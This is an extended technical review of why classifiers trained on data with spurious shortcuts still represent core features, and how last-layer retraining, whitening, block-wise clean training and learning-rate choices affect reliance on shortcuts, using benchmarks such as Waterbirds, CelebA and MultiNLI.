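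One proposed explanation for why retraining works starts with neural collapse, the tendency of a network's representations of training examples to converge on the mean of their class. Most waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are pictured on water, so those images dominate the class mean, and a last layer that separates the class means would be biased towards the background. Collapse happens only on training data, so a new last layer fitted to unseen images would use representations that had not collapsed. Gradient descent would gradually bring this layer to the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes and, under certain conditions, also has the best worst-group accuracy.

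To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues compared the spread within classes with the spread between them:

NC₁ = tr(Σ_within Σ_between⁺) / number of classes

Here Σ_within is the covariance of the activations around their class means, Σ_between is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. For ResNet-50, the two matrices would take up 150 gigabytes of memory, so the trace was estimated from products with random vectors, which needed about two megabytes.

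On all four standard benchmarks, NC₁ fell during the first few epochs and then levelled off without approaching zero, even after more than three times the usual training. The measurement used 100,352 activations per image, which matches ResNet-50's 2,048 channels at 49 positions before averaging. It may therefore not describe the 2,048 numbers that the last layer receives.

The second half of the explanation also failed. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data poorly predicted its test accuracy, with correlations no higher than 0.53. Even after ten times the usual number of training steps, the new layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution.

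Hill and colleagues then tested whether balance was responsible. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the held-out set, and kept the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the networks without retraining on the held-out examples. Retraining tended to help only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. A retrained network was about as accurate as one trained at the held-out ratio throughout, most noticeably on CivilComments.

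Averaged over the five held-out ratios, the correlation between worst-group accuracy after standard training and after retraining was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. A small transformer gave similar results to ResNet-50 on the two image datasets.

Retraining on data with the benchmarks' natural group proportions either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by no more than one standard deviation. Earlier methods that seemed to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly. One of them, Automatic Feature Reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γ*p*), where *p* is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one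 with *p* = 0.95. The original network does worst on mismatched examples, so they receive most of the weight.

Poor results from retraining the last layer on an unbalanced held-out set are only weak evidence that the core feature is missing, because the shortcut still helps the classifier fit such data. If a feature extractor trained on biased data does about as well, once its last layer is retrained on better-balanced data, as a network trained entirely on better-balanced data, then biased training can't have damaged the extractor much.

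But the experiments don't show where the core feature came from, because all the networks were pretrained and Hill and colleagues did not fit a new layer to the pretrained weights alone.

### Where the argument holds

The first and third premises have to be judged separately for each dataset:

| Training data and starting weights | Does the new layer do well in the worst group? | Did training learn or keep the core feature? |
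|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ImageNet weights | Yes | Kept it, and improved it slightly |
| Waterbirds, random weights | No | Learned very little, perhaps for lack of images |
| CelebA, random or ImageNet weights | Yes | Learned it |
| MultiNLI, pretrained BERT | Moderately | Learned it, with the help of pretraining |
| CivilComments, pretrained BERT | Moderately | Unknown without a pretrained baseline |
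| Dominoes, shortcut right 95% or 99% of the time | Yes | Learned it |
| Dominoes, perfect shortcut, sevens and nines | Yes | Learned it |
| Dominoes, perfect shortcut, coats and dresses | Yes | No more than the shortcut alone would teach |
| Dominoes, perfect shortcut, cars and trucks | No | No more than the shortcut alone would teach |
| Skin lesions, pretrained ResNet-50 | Moderately | Unknown without a pretrained baseline |

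The evidence that the shortcut did not suppress the core feature is strongest for the Dominoes images with an imperfect shortcut. Those networks had no pretraining, and with new last layers they beat the shortcut-only control and almost matched networks trained on the core feature alone. The Waterbirds evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that training did not make the bird less decodable than it already was from ImageNet weights.

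## Why a last layer gives little weight to a feature it could read

After training on Waterbirds, a network still represents the bird well enough for a new last layer to use it. The old last layer had the same information, but with the weights it learned, the background determines the prediction for many images where the bird and background don't match.

### The bird and the background add up

Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the scores a trained Waterbirds network gave to three versions of each test image: the whole picture, the bird on plain grey, and the background without the bird. The first score was close to the sum of the other two:

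score(bird on background) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

A linear last layer always adds up its inputs, but the extractor before it is nonlinear and could have mixed bird and background in any way. The result therefore suggests that the extractor processes the two almost independently.

So, as in the second toy network, the bird contributes about the same amount to the score on any background, but a mismatched background can outweigh it. Overall, the scores for birds alone correlated more strongly with the whole-image scores than the scores for backgrounds alone did, which fits with this kind of network still getting most mismatched images right.

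Qiu and colleagues found a similar division inside small networks trained on artificial data. The shortcut was the parity of four bits, and the core feature was the parity of ten. The hidden units split into two groups: one gave its largest weights to the shortcut's bits, the other to the core feature's. The shortcut group remained after the network learned the core feature, and when the shortcut was a strong predictor, the last-layer weights on that group stayed about the same. Across several datasets, retraining the last layer on balanced data helped mainly because it reduced those weights.

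### Twenty-six entries for colour and four for shape

A last layer may give a shortcut too much weight because the representation contains too many copies of it. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) proposed this explanation in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to reconcile the finding that networks rely on only the simplest features with the finding that their representations also contain harder ones. Their feature replication hypothesis is that training stores a simple feature in many entries of the representation and a complex feature in only a few.

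Addepalli and colleagues tested it on handwritten ones and fives. In the training images, the ones were reddish and the fives greenish, with a small overlap between the two colour ranges, while the shape always determined the label. The network had four layers, a representation of 32 entries and a single output score. They counted an entry as a colour entry if its correlation with the colour was above 0.9, and did the same for shape. They found 26 colour entries and 4 shape entries. On test digits with random colours, the average correlation with the score was 0.81 for the colour entries and 0.61 for the shape entries. Accuracy on these digits was 59.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

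The paper describes colour as only weakly correlated with the label, which seems to understate the correlation. If the colours are spread evenly over the two ranges, about 3% of the images fall in the overlap, and colour alone would classify about 98% of the training images correctly. It is less surprising that the network favoured an easy feature that was nearly perfect than if it had favoured a poor one. The count of 26 to 4 also comes from a single small network, so it illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests how general it is.

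### What the copies do to the weights

Suppose that the shortcut and the core feature are equally clean. Each equals the label *y* (+1 or −1) plus noise between −0.5 and 0.5, so each always has the right sign in training. The representation holds *d* copies of the shortcut and *k* copies of the core feature. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

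minimise *w*₁² + *w*₂² + …  subject to  *y*(*w* · *e*(*x*)) ≥ 1 for every example

Addepalli and colleagues solve this for a single copy of the core feature, and the same argument works for any *k*:

1. In the hardest example, every entry is at its weakest, 0.5 times the label. The condition then requires the weights to sum to at least 2.
2. Among all weights that sum to 2, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so each entry gets 2/(*d* + *k*).
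3. In every other example the entries are at least as strong, so these weights satisfy all the conditions.

With *d* = 26 shortcut entries and *k* = 4 core entries, each entry gets a weight of 2/30, or about 0.067. The shortcut's total weight is 26 × 0.067 = 1.73, and the core feature's is 0.27. When the two features disagree, the score for the correct label is typically 0.27 − 1.73 = −1.46. Even in the conflict most favourable to the core feature, with the core at 1.5 and the shortcut at −0.5, the score is 0.40 − 0.87 = −0.47. A negative score means a wrong answer, so this classifier gets every conflicting image wrong, although any one of the four core entries could classify all of them correctly by itself.

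The reason is that a penalty on squared weights is smaller when influence is spread over many entries. To give a feature a total weight of *T* through *n* copies, each copy needs a weight of *T*/*n*, so the penalty is *n*(*T*/*n*)² = *T*²/*n*. For the same total weight, the penalty is 26 times smaller with 26 copies than with one.

### Why training tends towards this classifier

Standard training doesn't explicitly ask for a wide margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier anyway, if a linear classifier can fit all the training examples and the loss has no added penalty on the weights. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero. Once every example is on the correct side, larger weights always reduce the loss a little more, so the weights keep growing. Each example's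 pull on them shrinks roughly as e^(−margin), where the margin is its score in the correct direction. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the updates. After enough steps the weight vector is essentially a sum of those hardest examples, and a classifier built in that way is the maximum-margin one. In their notation,

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*)

where *t* is the number of steps, *ŵ* is the maximum-margin solution, and the remainder *ρ*(*t*) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

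Convergence is very slow. The loss falls as 1/*t*, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log *t*, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes late training as a phase in which the weights mostly grow and slowly rotate towards their final direction. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that much larger step sizes improve the rate to log *t*/√*t* for linear models with an exponential loss. Ordinary training runs may stop well short of the limit, as Hill and colleagues saw when they measured margins. Some optimisers have a different limit, and Soudry and colleagues give the widely used Adam as an example.

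In the example with copies, slow convergence makes little difference to the imbalance. If the weights start at zero, every training example initially counts equally in the gradient, and the first step changes the weight of every copy by the same amount. After this step, the total weights are in the ratio 26 to 4, as they are in the limit.

A more serious difficulty is that the derivation assumes the shortcut is right in every training example, but Waterbirds contains 240 images where it is wrong. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider the simplest such case, in which the core feature is exactly the label and the shortcut usually matches it. Let *C* be the total contribution of the core feature and *S* that of the shortcut. The matched examples require *C* + *S* ≥ 1 and the mismatched ones *C* − *S* ≥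 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both have *S* = 0, however many copies of the shortcut there are. So a few clean counterexamples should make the maximum-margin classifier ignore the shortcut.

A maximum-margin classifier can rely on background colour even when it could separate the classes without it. Nagarajan and colleagues took handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They passed the digits through a random nonlinear layer and added one more entry for a background colour. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes, but as the colour's agreement with the label in training rose from 50% towards 100%, the classifier did worse on test images with the colours reversed.

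Mathematical work on this problem offers two reasons. The first is again slow convergence. Nagarajan and colleagues show that when training stops after a finite time, the classifier can keep some weight on the shortcut even where the maximum-margin solution would have none, and that this weight may decay only as 1/log *t*. The second is that a real representation has many entries that are irrelevant to the task. A classifier can use them to fit the few mismatched images individually and rely on the shortcut for the rest. Copies of the shortcut reduce the weight norm this requires, so replication probably still matters in Waterbirds, but the exact figures of 1.73 and 0.27 don't apply there.

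### Requiring the score to reflect every feature

Addepalli and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the extractor frozen and the training data unchanged. They retrain the last layer together with a second map, *T*, that has to reconstruct the representation from the score:

loss = classification loss + λ ‖*e*(*x*) − *T*(score(*x*))‖

If the score depends almost entirely on colour, *T* can't recover the shape entries and the penalty is high. In one version the penalty depends on the worst-reconstructed entry, so 26 well-reconstructed colour entries can't make up for one badly reconstructed shape entry. When there is one copy of the core feature, minimising this reconstruction error provably makes the total weight on the shortcut's copies equal to the weight on the core feature.

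On the coloured digits, accuracy with random colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%. The score's correlation with the colour entries fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and its correlation with the shape entries rose from 0.61 to 0.65. The small gain is about what one should expect from a method that isn't told which feature is the shortcut. When two features with equal totals conflict, they cancel out, and noise determines the answer. Deep Feature Reweighting can improve accuracy more because its balanced data make the shortcut useless.

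They also tried a ten-class version of the stacked digits and photographs. Here the digit and the photograph had separate extractors, each of which supplied 512 entries, and both halves always indicated the correct class in training. To measure how well the network could classify from the photograph, they replaced the digit's entries with their average. These are the accuracies in percent:

| What they trained | Training data | Accuracy from the photograph |
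|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Matching halves | 51.9 |
| New last layer | Matching halves | 52.7 |
| New last layer with the reconstruction penalty | Matching halves | 59.1 |
| New last layer | Digits shuffled | 65.1 |
| Whole network | Digits shuffled | 88.5 |

The penalty recovered about half of what a new last layer could gain from shuffled digits. The number of entries can't be the whole explanation, since the two halves had equally many. The digit's entries may have varied more strongly or more consistently with the class, which would have a similar effect to extra copies.

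### Rescaling the representation

Having more copies of a feature is a special case of having more variance. If *d* entries hold the same feature, the direction in which they all rise together has *d* times the variance of a single entry. The penalty *T*²/*n* is therefore an instance of the one Holstege and colleagues derived for logistic regression, which penalizes influence along a direction less the more the representation varies in it. They also show that the maximum-margin classifier has the same bias toward high-variance directions, even without an explicit penalty.

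To whiten the representation, they compute

*z* = Λ^(−1/2) *U*ᵀ(*e*(*x*) − mean)

The columns of *U* are the directions in which the representation varies independently, and Λ holds the variance along each. Whitening is reversible, so a linear layer can express the same rules before and after it, but the size of the weights each rule needs changes. With 26 noisy copies of one feature and 4 of another, whitening would leave two directions, and by symmetry the maximum-margin classifier would give both features a total weight of 1.

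When the shortcut is sometimes wrong, whitening does better than equal weights. Holstege and colleagues show that the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at least 1, so it avoids giving any example a larger margin than necessary. A shortcut raises the margins of matched examples and lowers those of mismatched ones, whereas a clean core feature gives all examples nearly the same margin.

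They work this out for artificial data with more noise entries than training examples. The core feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation σ, the shortcut is γ times as large, and ρ is the correlation between the label and the attribute behind the shortcut. As the dataset grows, the weights approach

*w*(core) = (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²)  and  *w*(shortcut) = ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²)),  with ζ = 1 + σ²

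In the simulations, σ was 0.1, γ was 5, and the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, so ρ was 0.8. With these values, the formulas give a weight of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.004 for the shortcut. The shortcut's values are five times larger, but it still contributes only about 0.02. Without whitening, logistic regression relied on the shortcut much more and used the noise entries to fit the examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label.

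For the benchmarks, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, then fitted a new last layer to the training data, weighting the classes equally and using no group labels. Besides the 13.5-point gain on Waterbirds, whitening significantly raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The classifiers relied mostly on directions with large variance before whitening, and on directions with much less variance afterwards. Because whitening adds no information, the gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that part of the neglect came from how strongly the representation expressed each feature.

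On MultiNLI the classifier also shifted to smaller directions, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and that the task may sometimes need them. Whitening helps only where the shortcut occupies the large directions. It can also do harm when the representation has about as many entries as there are examples, because it then inflates directions that contain mostly noise. Holstege and colleagues reduced this problem with an estimator that adjusts each variance before rescaling.

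### Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

Most of the evidence for replication comes from small networks. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from its representation, each a direction found by an algorithm that breaks activations down into recurring parts. They measured a feature's complexity by how late in the network it becomes readable:

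complexity = 1 − average over layers of (*R*² × variance of the feature)

*R*² is the share of a feature's variation that a linear probe on a given layer can predict. Simple features, such as grass and sky, can be read from early layers, while complex ones, such as whiskers and insect legs, can be read only near the end of the network. A feature's importance is the average size of its contribution to the class score, which is easy to calculate because only a linear layer lies between the feature and the score.

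Complex features tended to be less important than simple ones after 90 epochs of training but not after one, so the preference for simple features must have developed during training. Fel and colleagues also hid between 10% and 90% of the entries in the representation and checked how much of each feature remained. Complex features lost more, so the network stored them less redundantly. The replication hypothesis predicts this result, and neither the network nor the images were designed to produce it.

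The link between complexity and importance is only a correlation, and importance here combines a feature's weight with how often and how strongly the feature occurs. A complex feature found in few photographs will have low importance even if its weight is large. The most important features also became simpler as training went on, so importance may affect complexity as well as being affected by it. The complex features still contributed to the network's accuracy, which fell noticeably when Fel and colleagues removed them progressively, starting with the most complex.

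### Neglect with a cause in the representation

In the experiment with stacked digits and photographs, fitting a new last layer to the same training data raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. The new layer ended up with almost the same weights as the old one, which suggests that the low weight on the core feature resulted from the representation and the training data together rather than from an accident of the original training run.

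Neglect and suppression are therefore compatible explanations. Training can leave a core feature readable but store it in fewer entries, or with less variance, than the shortcut, and an ordinary last layer then gives it too little influence. The same network may also have learned the feature poorly. With shuffled digits, a new last layer reached 65.1% accuracy from the photograph, while a network trained throughout on such data reached 88.5%, so better last-layer weights could close only part of the gap.

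## How the error divides between the representation and the last layer

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov measured how much each part of a network contributes to the error by training some layers on data with a shortcut and the other layers on the same data without it. They report results for several datasets.

### Two ways to split the same error

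Suppose two networks have the same design. One trains on clean data, in which the shortcut feature doesn't predict the label, and the other on skewed data, in which it nearly always does. Both are then tested on clean data. Let E(extractor, last layer) be the test error, with C for a part trained on clean data and S for a part trained on skewed data. The excess error caused by the shortcut is

excess = E(S, S) − E(C, C)

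Dividing it between the two parts requires a hybrid network, and there are two to choose from. With a clean extractor and a skewed last layer, the split is

excess = [E(S, S) − E(C, S)] + [E(C, S) − E(C, C)]

Tsoy and Konstantinov call the first bracket spurious feature encoding. It is the error that disappears when a clean extractor replaces the skewed one. The second bracket, core feature underutilisation, is the error that remains because the last layer trained on skewed data. With a skewed extractor and a clean last layer, the split is

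excess = [E(S, C) − E(C, C)] + [E(S, S) − E(S, C)]

The first bracket is core feature forgetting, the error that remains when the last layer is trained on clean data. The second is spurious feature amplification, the error that training the last layer this way removes.

The two splits can give opposite results. The toy network with the representation (*s*, *c*) and last-layer weights of 1 and 0.1 misclassifies both mismatched groups. A clean last layer would have weights of 0 and 1 and make no errors, so the split with the skewed extractor attributes the whole excess to the last layer. A clean extractor might output (0, *c*), because the background didn't help in its training. Any positive weight on *c* would then give the right answer, so the split with the clean extractor attributes the whole excess to the extractor. Both splits are correct, because the error requires both an extractor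 that supplies the shortcut and a last layer that uses it.

Of the four quantities, core forgetting comes closest to measuring whether the harder feature is missing. In the toy network it is zero.

### Training the hybrids

Refitting a layer after training would not be a fair comparison, because the original layer developed together with the rest of the network and the new one would start from a finished extractor. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train two networks in parallel. To build a hybrid with a clean extractor, they repeat these steps:

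1. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of it.
2. Update one network on the clean batch and the other on the skewed batch.
3. Copy the clean network's extractor into the other network, so that only its last layer keeps what it learned from the skewed batch.

Swapping the roles of the two datasets gives the other hybrid. Every layer gets the same number of updates from the same optimiser, and only the data differ.

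They used three datasets. In CIFAR-10, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph, with a different digit for each class. In Waterbirds they replaced the backgrounds, and in CelebA they resampled the images to link gender with hair colour. To make the skewed data, with probability 15/16 or 127/128 they replaced each clean image with one whose shortcut matched the label. Because a random Waterbirds background already matches the bird half the time, the background matched in about 96.9% or 99.6% of images.

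Three of the four architectures, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T, are convolutional networks, and the fourth, DeiT-Ti, is a small vision transformer. In the main experiments, all four started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

### Repairing either part removes most of the error

The table shows the percentage of the excess error that disappears when only the last layer or only the extractor trains on clean data. It covers the stronger correlation and the more visible version of the digit.

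| Network | CIFAR-10: clean last layer | CIFAR-10: clean extractor | Waterbirds: clean last layer | Waterbirds: clean extractor | CelebA: clean last layer | CelebA: clean extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 80.6 | 99.9 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 99.9 | 67.0 | 99.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 |
| VGG-11 | 75.7 | 100.0 | 67.3 | 99.4 | 66.9 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 80.7 | 100.1 | 79.8 | 99.8 | 87.9 | 82.5 |

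A clean last layer removes 67% to 88% of the excess error, which leaves 12% to 33% as core forgetting in the extractor. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. A clean last layer would lower the second figure to about 7.4%, and a clean extractor would lower it to about 2.2%.

In every row and dataset, the two figures add up to far more than 100%. So a statement such as "two thirds of the error is in the last layer" holds only for a particular swap, and doesn't mean that the extractor is responsible for just one third.

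The result for clean extractors was near-perfect even though their last layers trained on data in which the shortcut was almost always right. A further test on CIFAR-10 explains why. When every digit matched the label, a fully skewed ResNet-18 had an error rate of only 0.3%, because it could use the digit. The hybrid with a clean extractor and a skewed last layer had an error rate of 4.2%, the same as the fully clean network. Using the digit would have greatly reduced the hybrid's errors, so the extractor can't have supplied it in a form that the last layer readily learned to use. The separation was less complete on CelebA, where up to 17.5% of the excess error remained with a clean extractor, possibly because hair and gender overlap in a photograph more than a bird and its background do.

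The figure for core forgetting may be somewhat too high because the clean last layer was trained on the same birds or faces as the skewed extractor. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a last layer works better when fitted to examples that were not used to train the extractor.

### A stronger shortcut harms both parts

For DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, a clean last layer removed 63.7% of the excess at the weaker correlation and 80.6% at the stronger one. The excess itself grew from 5.2 to 14.1 percentage points. The part that a clean last layer removed rose from about 3.3 to 11.4 points, and the part that remained rose from about 1.9 to 2.7, so the larger percentage removed does not show that a stronger shortcut does less harm to the extractor. The coloured digits showed the same pattern.

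Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained networks from random weights, providing a control that earlier work on Waterbirds lacked. ResNet-18 had an error of 7.1% after training with random backgrounds and 36.7% after training with the stronger shortcut. A clean last layer removed 65.7% of the difference, leaving an error of about 17%, compared with 22% for always answering "landbird". The shortcut therefore considerably damaged what this extractor learned about birds, compared with an extractor trained on as many images without it. It may also have contributed to the low score that Kirichenko and colleagues got from random weights, although the shortcut was weaker in their data.

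### Where in the extractor the damage occurs

To locate the effects more precisely, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, with the final linear layer as the last, and moved the boundary between clean and skewed training one block at a time.

Most of the forgetting within the extractor happened in the block just before the last layer. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, that block accounted for 28.6 of the extractor's 33 percentage points. When the first four blocks were trained on skewed data and the last two on clean data, less than 5% of the excess remained. So the earlier blocks must have preserved nearly all the information about the bird that the later ones needed.

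The networks encoded the shortcut earlier, at a depth that depended on the shortcut. In DeiT-Ti, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the CIFAR-10 digit. On CelebA, the block before the last layer accounted for about 60% of the encoding in all four architectures.

Changing a single block gave less consistent results. In ConvNeXt-T, training only the fourth block on clean CIFAR-10 images removed 76% of the excess, although every other block trained on skewed images. In DeiT-Ti, the separate effects of the six blocks added up to about 151% of the excess. In VGG-11 on CelebA, training only the fifth block on clean images raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block encoded gender poorly, and that the other blocks compensated by mixing gender with hair colour, which corrupted the core feature.

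Their measurements partly predicted the effect of freezing particular blocks or changing their learning rate, but did not predict the effect of changing weight decay. The dataset and the architecture explained most of the variation in where networks encoded the shortcut (87.0% according to the paper's introduction, 83.8% according to its results). The optimiser and the frequency of the shortcut explained 62.3% or 57.0% of the variation in where networks forgot the core feature. These results do not establish a general rule about layers.

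### Noisy labels can turn neglect into suppression

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label perfectly. Real labels contain mistakes, and Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that such mistakes can decide whether standard training improves the core feature or damages it. Their model has a numerical label *y*, core inputs *x*₁ and shortcut inputs *x*₂:

*y* = *x*₁*β* + ε_core

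*x*₂ = *yγ* + ε_spu in training,  *x*₂ = ε_spu in the test

The vectors *β* and *γ* have length 1, and the two noise terms have variances η²_core and η²_spu. In the test, the shortcut inputs contain only noise. The network is linear and has two layers, an extractor *W* and a last layer *b*, so its output is *xWb*. Its training error is lowest when it gives the core feature a share α of the weight and the shortcut the rest:

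α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

The network thus combines two imperfect measurements of the label and gives the noisier one less weight.

Suppose the representation is a single number that holds this mixture. Let the core noise have a variance of 1 and the shortcut noise a variance of 4, so α is 0.8. Retraining the last layer can only rescale the mixture. Restoring the core feature to full strength requires multiplying by 1.25, which leaves the shortcut noise with a weight of 0.25 and adds 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to an unavoidable error of 1.

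With the variances reversed, α is 0.2. The new layer has to multiply by 5, which gives the shortcut noise a weight of 4 and adds 16 to an unavoidable error of 4. A smaller multiplier would add less noise but would underestimate the core feature. The core feature is present in both cases, but in the second the extractor mixes it so heavily with the shortcut that a linear layer can't recover it cleanly.

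Ye and colleagues prove that this pattern also holds for wider representations. If the core noise is smaller than the shortcut noise, then after *t* units of training time and a new last layer,

error ≤ (1 + η²_core/η²_spu) × lowest possible error + a term that shrinks as 1/*t*

If the core noise is larger, the paper instead proves a lower bound, and the error can be many times the minimum. The proofs assume unlimited data and infinitely small training steps.

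They tested the prediction on image networks with ImageNet weights by flipping labels. Core noise is the share of images whose label contradicts the core feature, and shortcut noise is the share whose label contradicts the shortcut. On Dominoes images, they compared how well a new last layer did before and after standard training. Training improved the result by 6.7 percentage points when core noise was lower than shortcut noise. As core noise rose or shortcut noise fell, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss of 12 points.

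The next table shows their worst-group accuracies, in percent, for Waterbirds with 5% shortcut noise after refitting the last layer. The groups are defined by background alone, so the figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

| Core noise | ImageNet features only | Standard training | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
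| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 92.4 |

Standard training helps until the core noise exceeds the shortcut noise, after which it does harm. The labels used to refit the last layer were also noisy, but the ImageNet features still performed well with them, so the decline must come from how training changed the extractor. On CelebA, where the shortcut noise is about 6%, training still helped, though its benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

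The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, runs principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the pretrained network's representation of the training images. It freezes those directions and trains a second copy of the network to supply the remaining features. Finally, it refits the last layer, which can draw on both sets. Since the frozen features don't depend on the labels, wrong labels can't damage them. In the linear model, the method provably approaches the lowest possible error if it freezes enough directions.

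It did slightly worse than standard training on Waterbirds with clean labels, and it uses a network twice as large. It also depends on the pretrained network already representing the core feature, as ImageNet networks do for birds.

Most of the favourable evidence on last-layer retraining comes from data in which the core feature is perfectly reliable. Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment is an exception. The harder feature was missing from the representation even when the shortcut was less reliable than the harder feature. This result is worse than the linear theory predicts, which ignores how hard a feature is to compute.

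### Which feature the network learns first

Qiu and colleagues add difficulty to the analysis. When the core feature is the parity of *c* bits and the shortcut the parity of *s* bits, out of *n* inputs in total, they calculate the gradient for each at the start of training. Leaving out constant factors, the shortcut's gradient exceeds the core feature's by a factor of

(2λ − 1) × *n*^((*c* − *s*)/2)

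where λ is the shortcut's predictivity. With 50 inputs and a core feature only two bits longer, a shortcut that is right 60% of the time starts with a gradient roughly ten times as large. If the two features are equally complex, the core feature has the advantage at any λ below 1. But even then the shortcut is not harmless: in experiments, shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature still slowed its learning substantially.

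A similar condition appears in Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They prove, for a very wide network, that the shortcut dominates early training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. At 95% agreement, a shortcut only slightly stronger than the core feature is enough. When a ResNet-50 was trained on Waterbirds, its scores for backgrounds alone settled much faster than those for birds alone. The proof, like the one for gradient starvation, concerns a network whose internal features barely change, so it explains early reliance on the shortcut better than it explains why a feature would be missing from the representation.

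### Neglect as a stage of training

After learning the shortcut, a network may represent the core feature for some time before using it enough. The simplified loss of Qiu and colleagues makes it possible to calculate when this changes. Let *m*_c be what the core feature contributes to the correct label's score, and *m*_s what the shortcut adds when it is right and subtracts when it is wrong:

loss = λ log(1 + e^(−*m*_c − *m*_s)) + (1 − λ) log(1 + e^(−*m*_c + *m*_s))

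For a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the best *m*_s is 2.94 when *m*_c is zero. As *m*_c grows, the best *m*_s falls, but never below 1.47, half its initial value. The network classifies a mismatched example correctly only if *m*_c is larger than *m*_s, which first happens when *m*_c reaches about 1.81. Below that value, the network gets every mismatched example wrong even though it has a useful core feature. A core contribution of 1.81 would by itself give the correct label a probability of 86%. For a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the core contribution needed is larger and would give a probability of 93%.

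This fits their finding that retraining the last layer helped most early in training, and it also explains why the shortcut persists after the network has learned the core feature. A shortcut that was right only about 60% of the time became less decodable later in training, but a strong shortcut remained decodable even with a penalty on the weights. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations where some units learned XOR late, the network did not forget the shortcut either.

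That network's hidden units divided into separate groups for the two features, as they did in the parity networks of Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues found the same division for "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one bit at a time. In image networks, few entries of the representation had large weights for both features. Qiu and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, units that have learned the shortcut receive no gradient towards the core feature. They conclude that a small network might never learn the core feature.

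The stages sometimes overlap. With the staircase functions, networks learned the core feature and the shortcut at the same time. In that case, methods that use a network's early mistakes to find mismatched examples worked poorly.

### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also affects how long a network keeps relying on the shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures at different learning rates, in most cases until they fitted every training example. Larger rates improved accuracy on data without the shortcut, up to the point where training became unstable. This held for coloured digits, for stacked digits and photographs, and for a transformer on CelebA.

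They attribute the gain to confident mistakes. Large steps make the weights, and therefore the scores, grow quickly while the network still follows the shortcut. In the earlier example, the 95 matched images and the 5 mismatched ones ended up pulling on the shortcut's weights with equal force, 4.75 each. If the network's scores grow to 5, the matched images pull with a force of only 0.6 and the mismatched ones with 5.0, so the next updates weaken the shortcut. In their experiments, networks in which mismatched examples reached a larger share of the loss during training tended to be more accurate without the shortcut, but this correlation does not prove the mechanism.

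Larger learning rates also changed the representation. Barsbey and colleagues measured how selectively each of its entries responded to one class on data without the shortcut, and found that selectivity rose with the learning rate. But an entry can become more selective without making the core feature easier to decode, for example if the feature was already easy to decode from a combination of entries. Kirichenko and colleagues found that most of the differences between training settings on Waterbirds disappeared after they refitted the last layer, so some of the benefit of a large learning rate may also come from changes to that layer.

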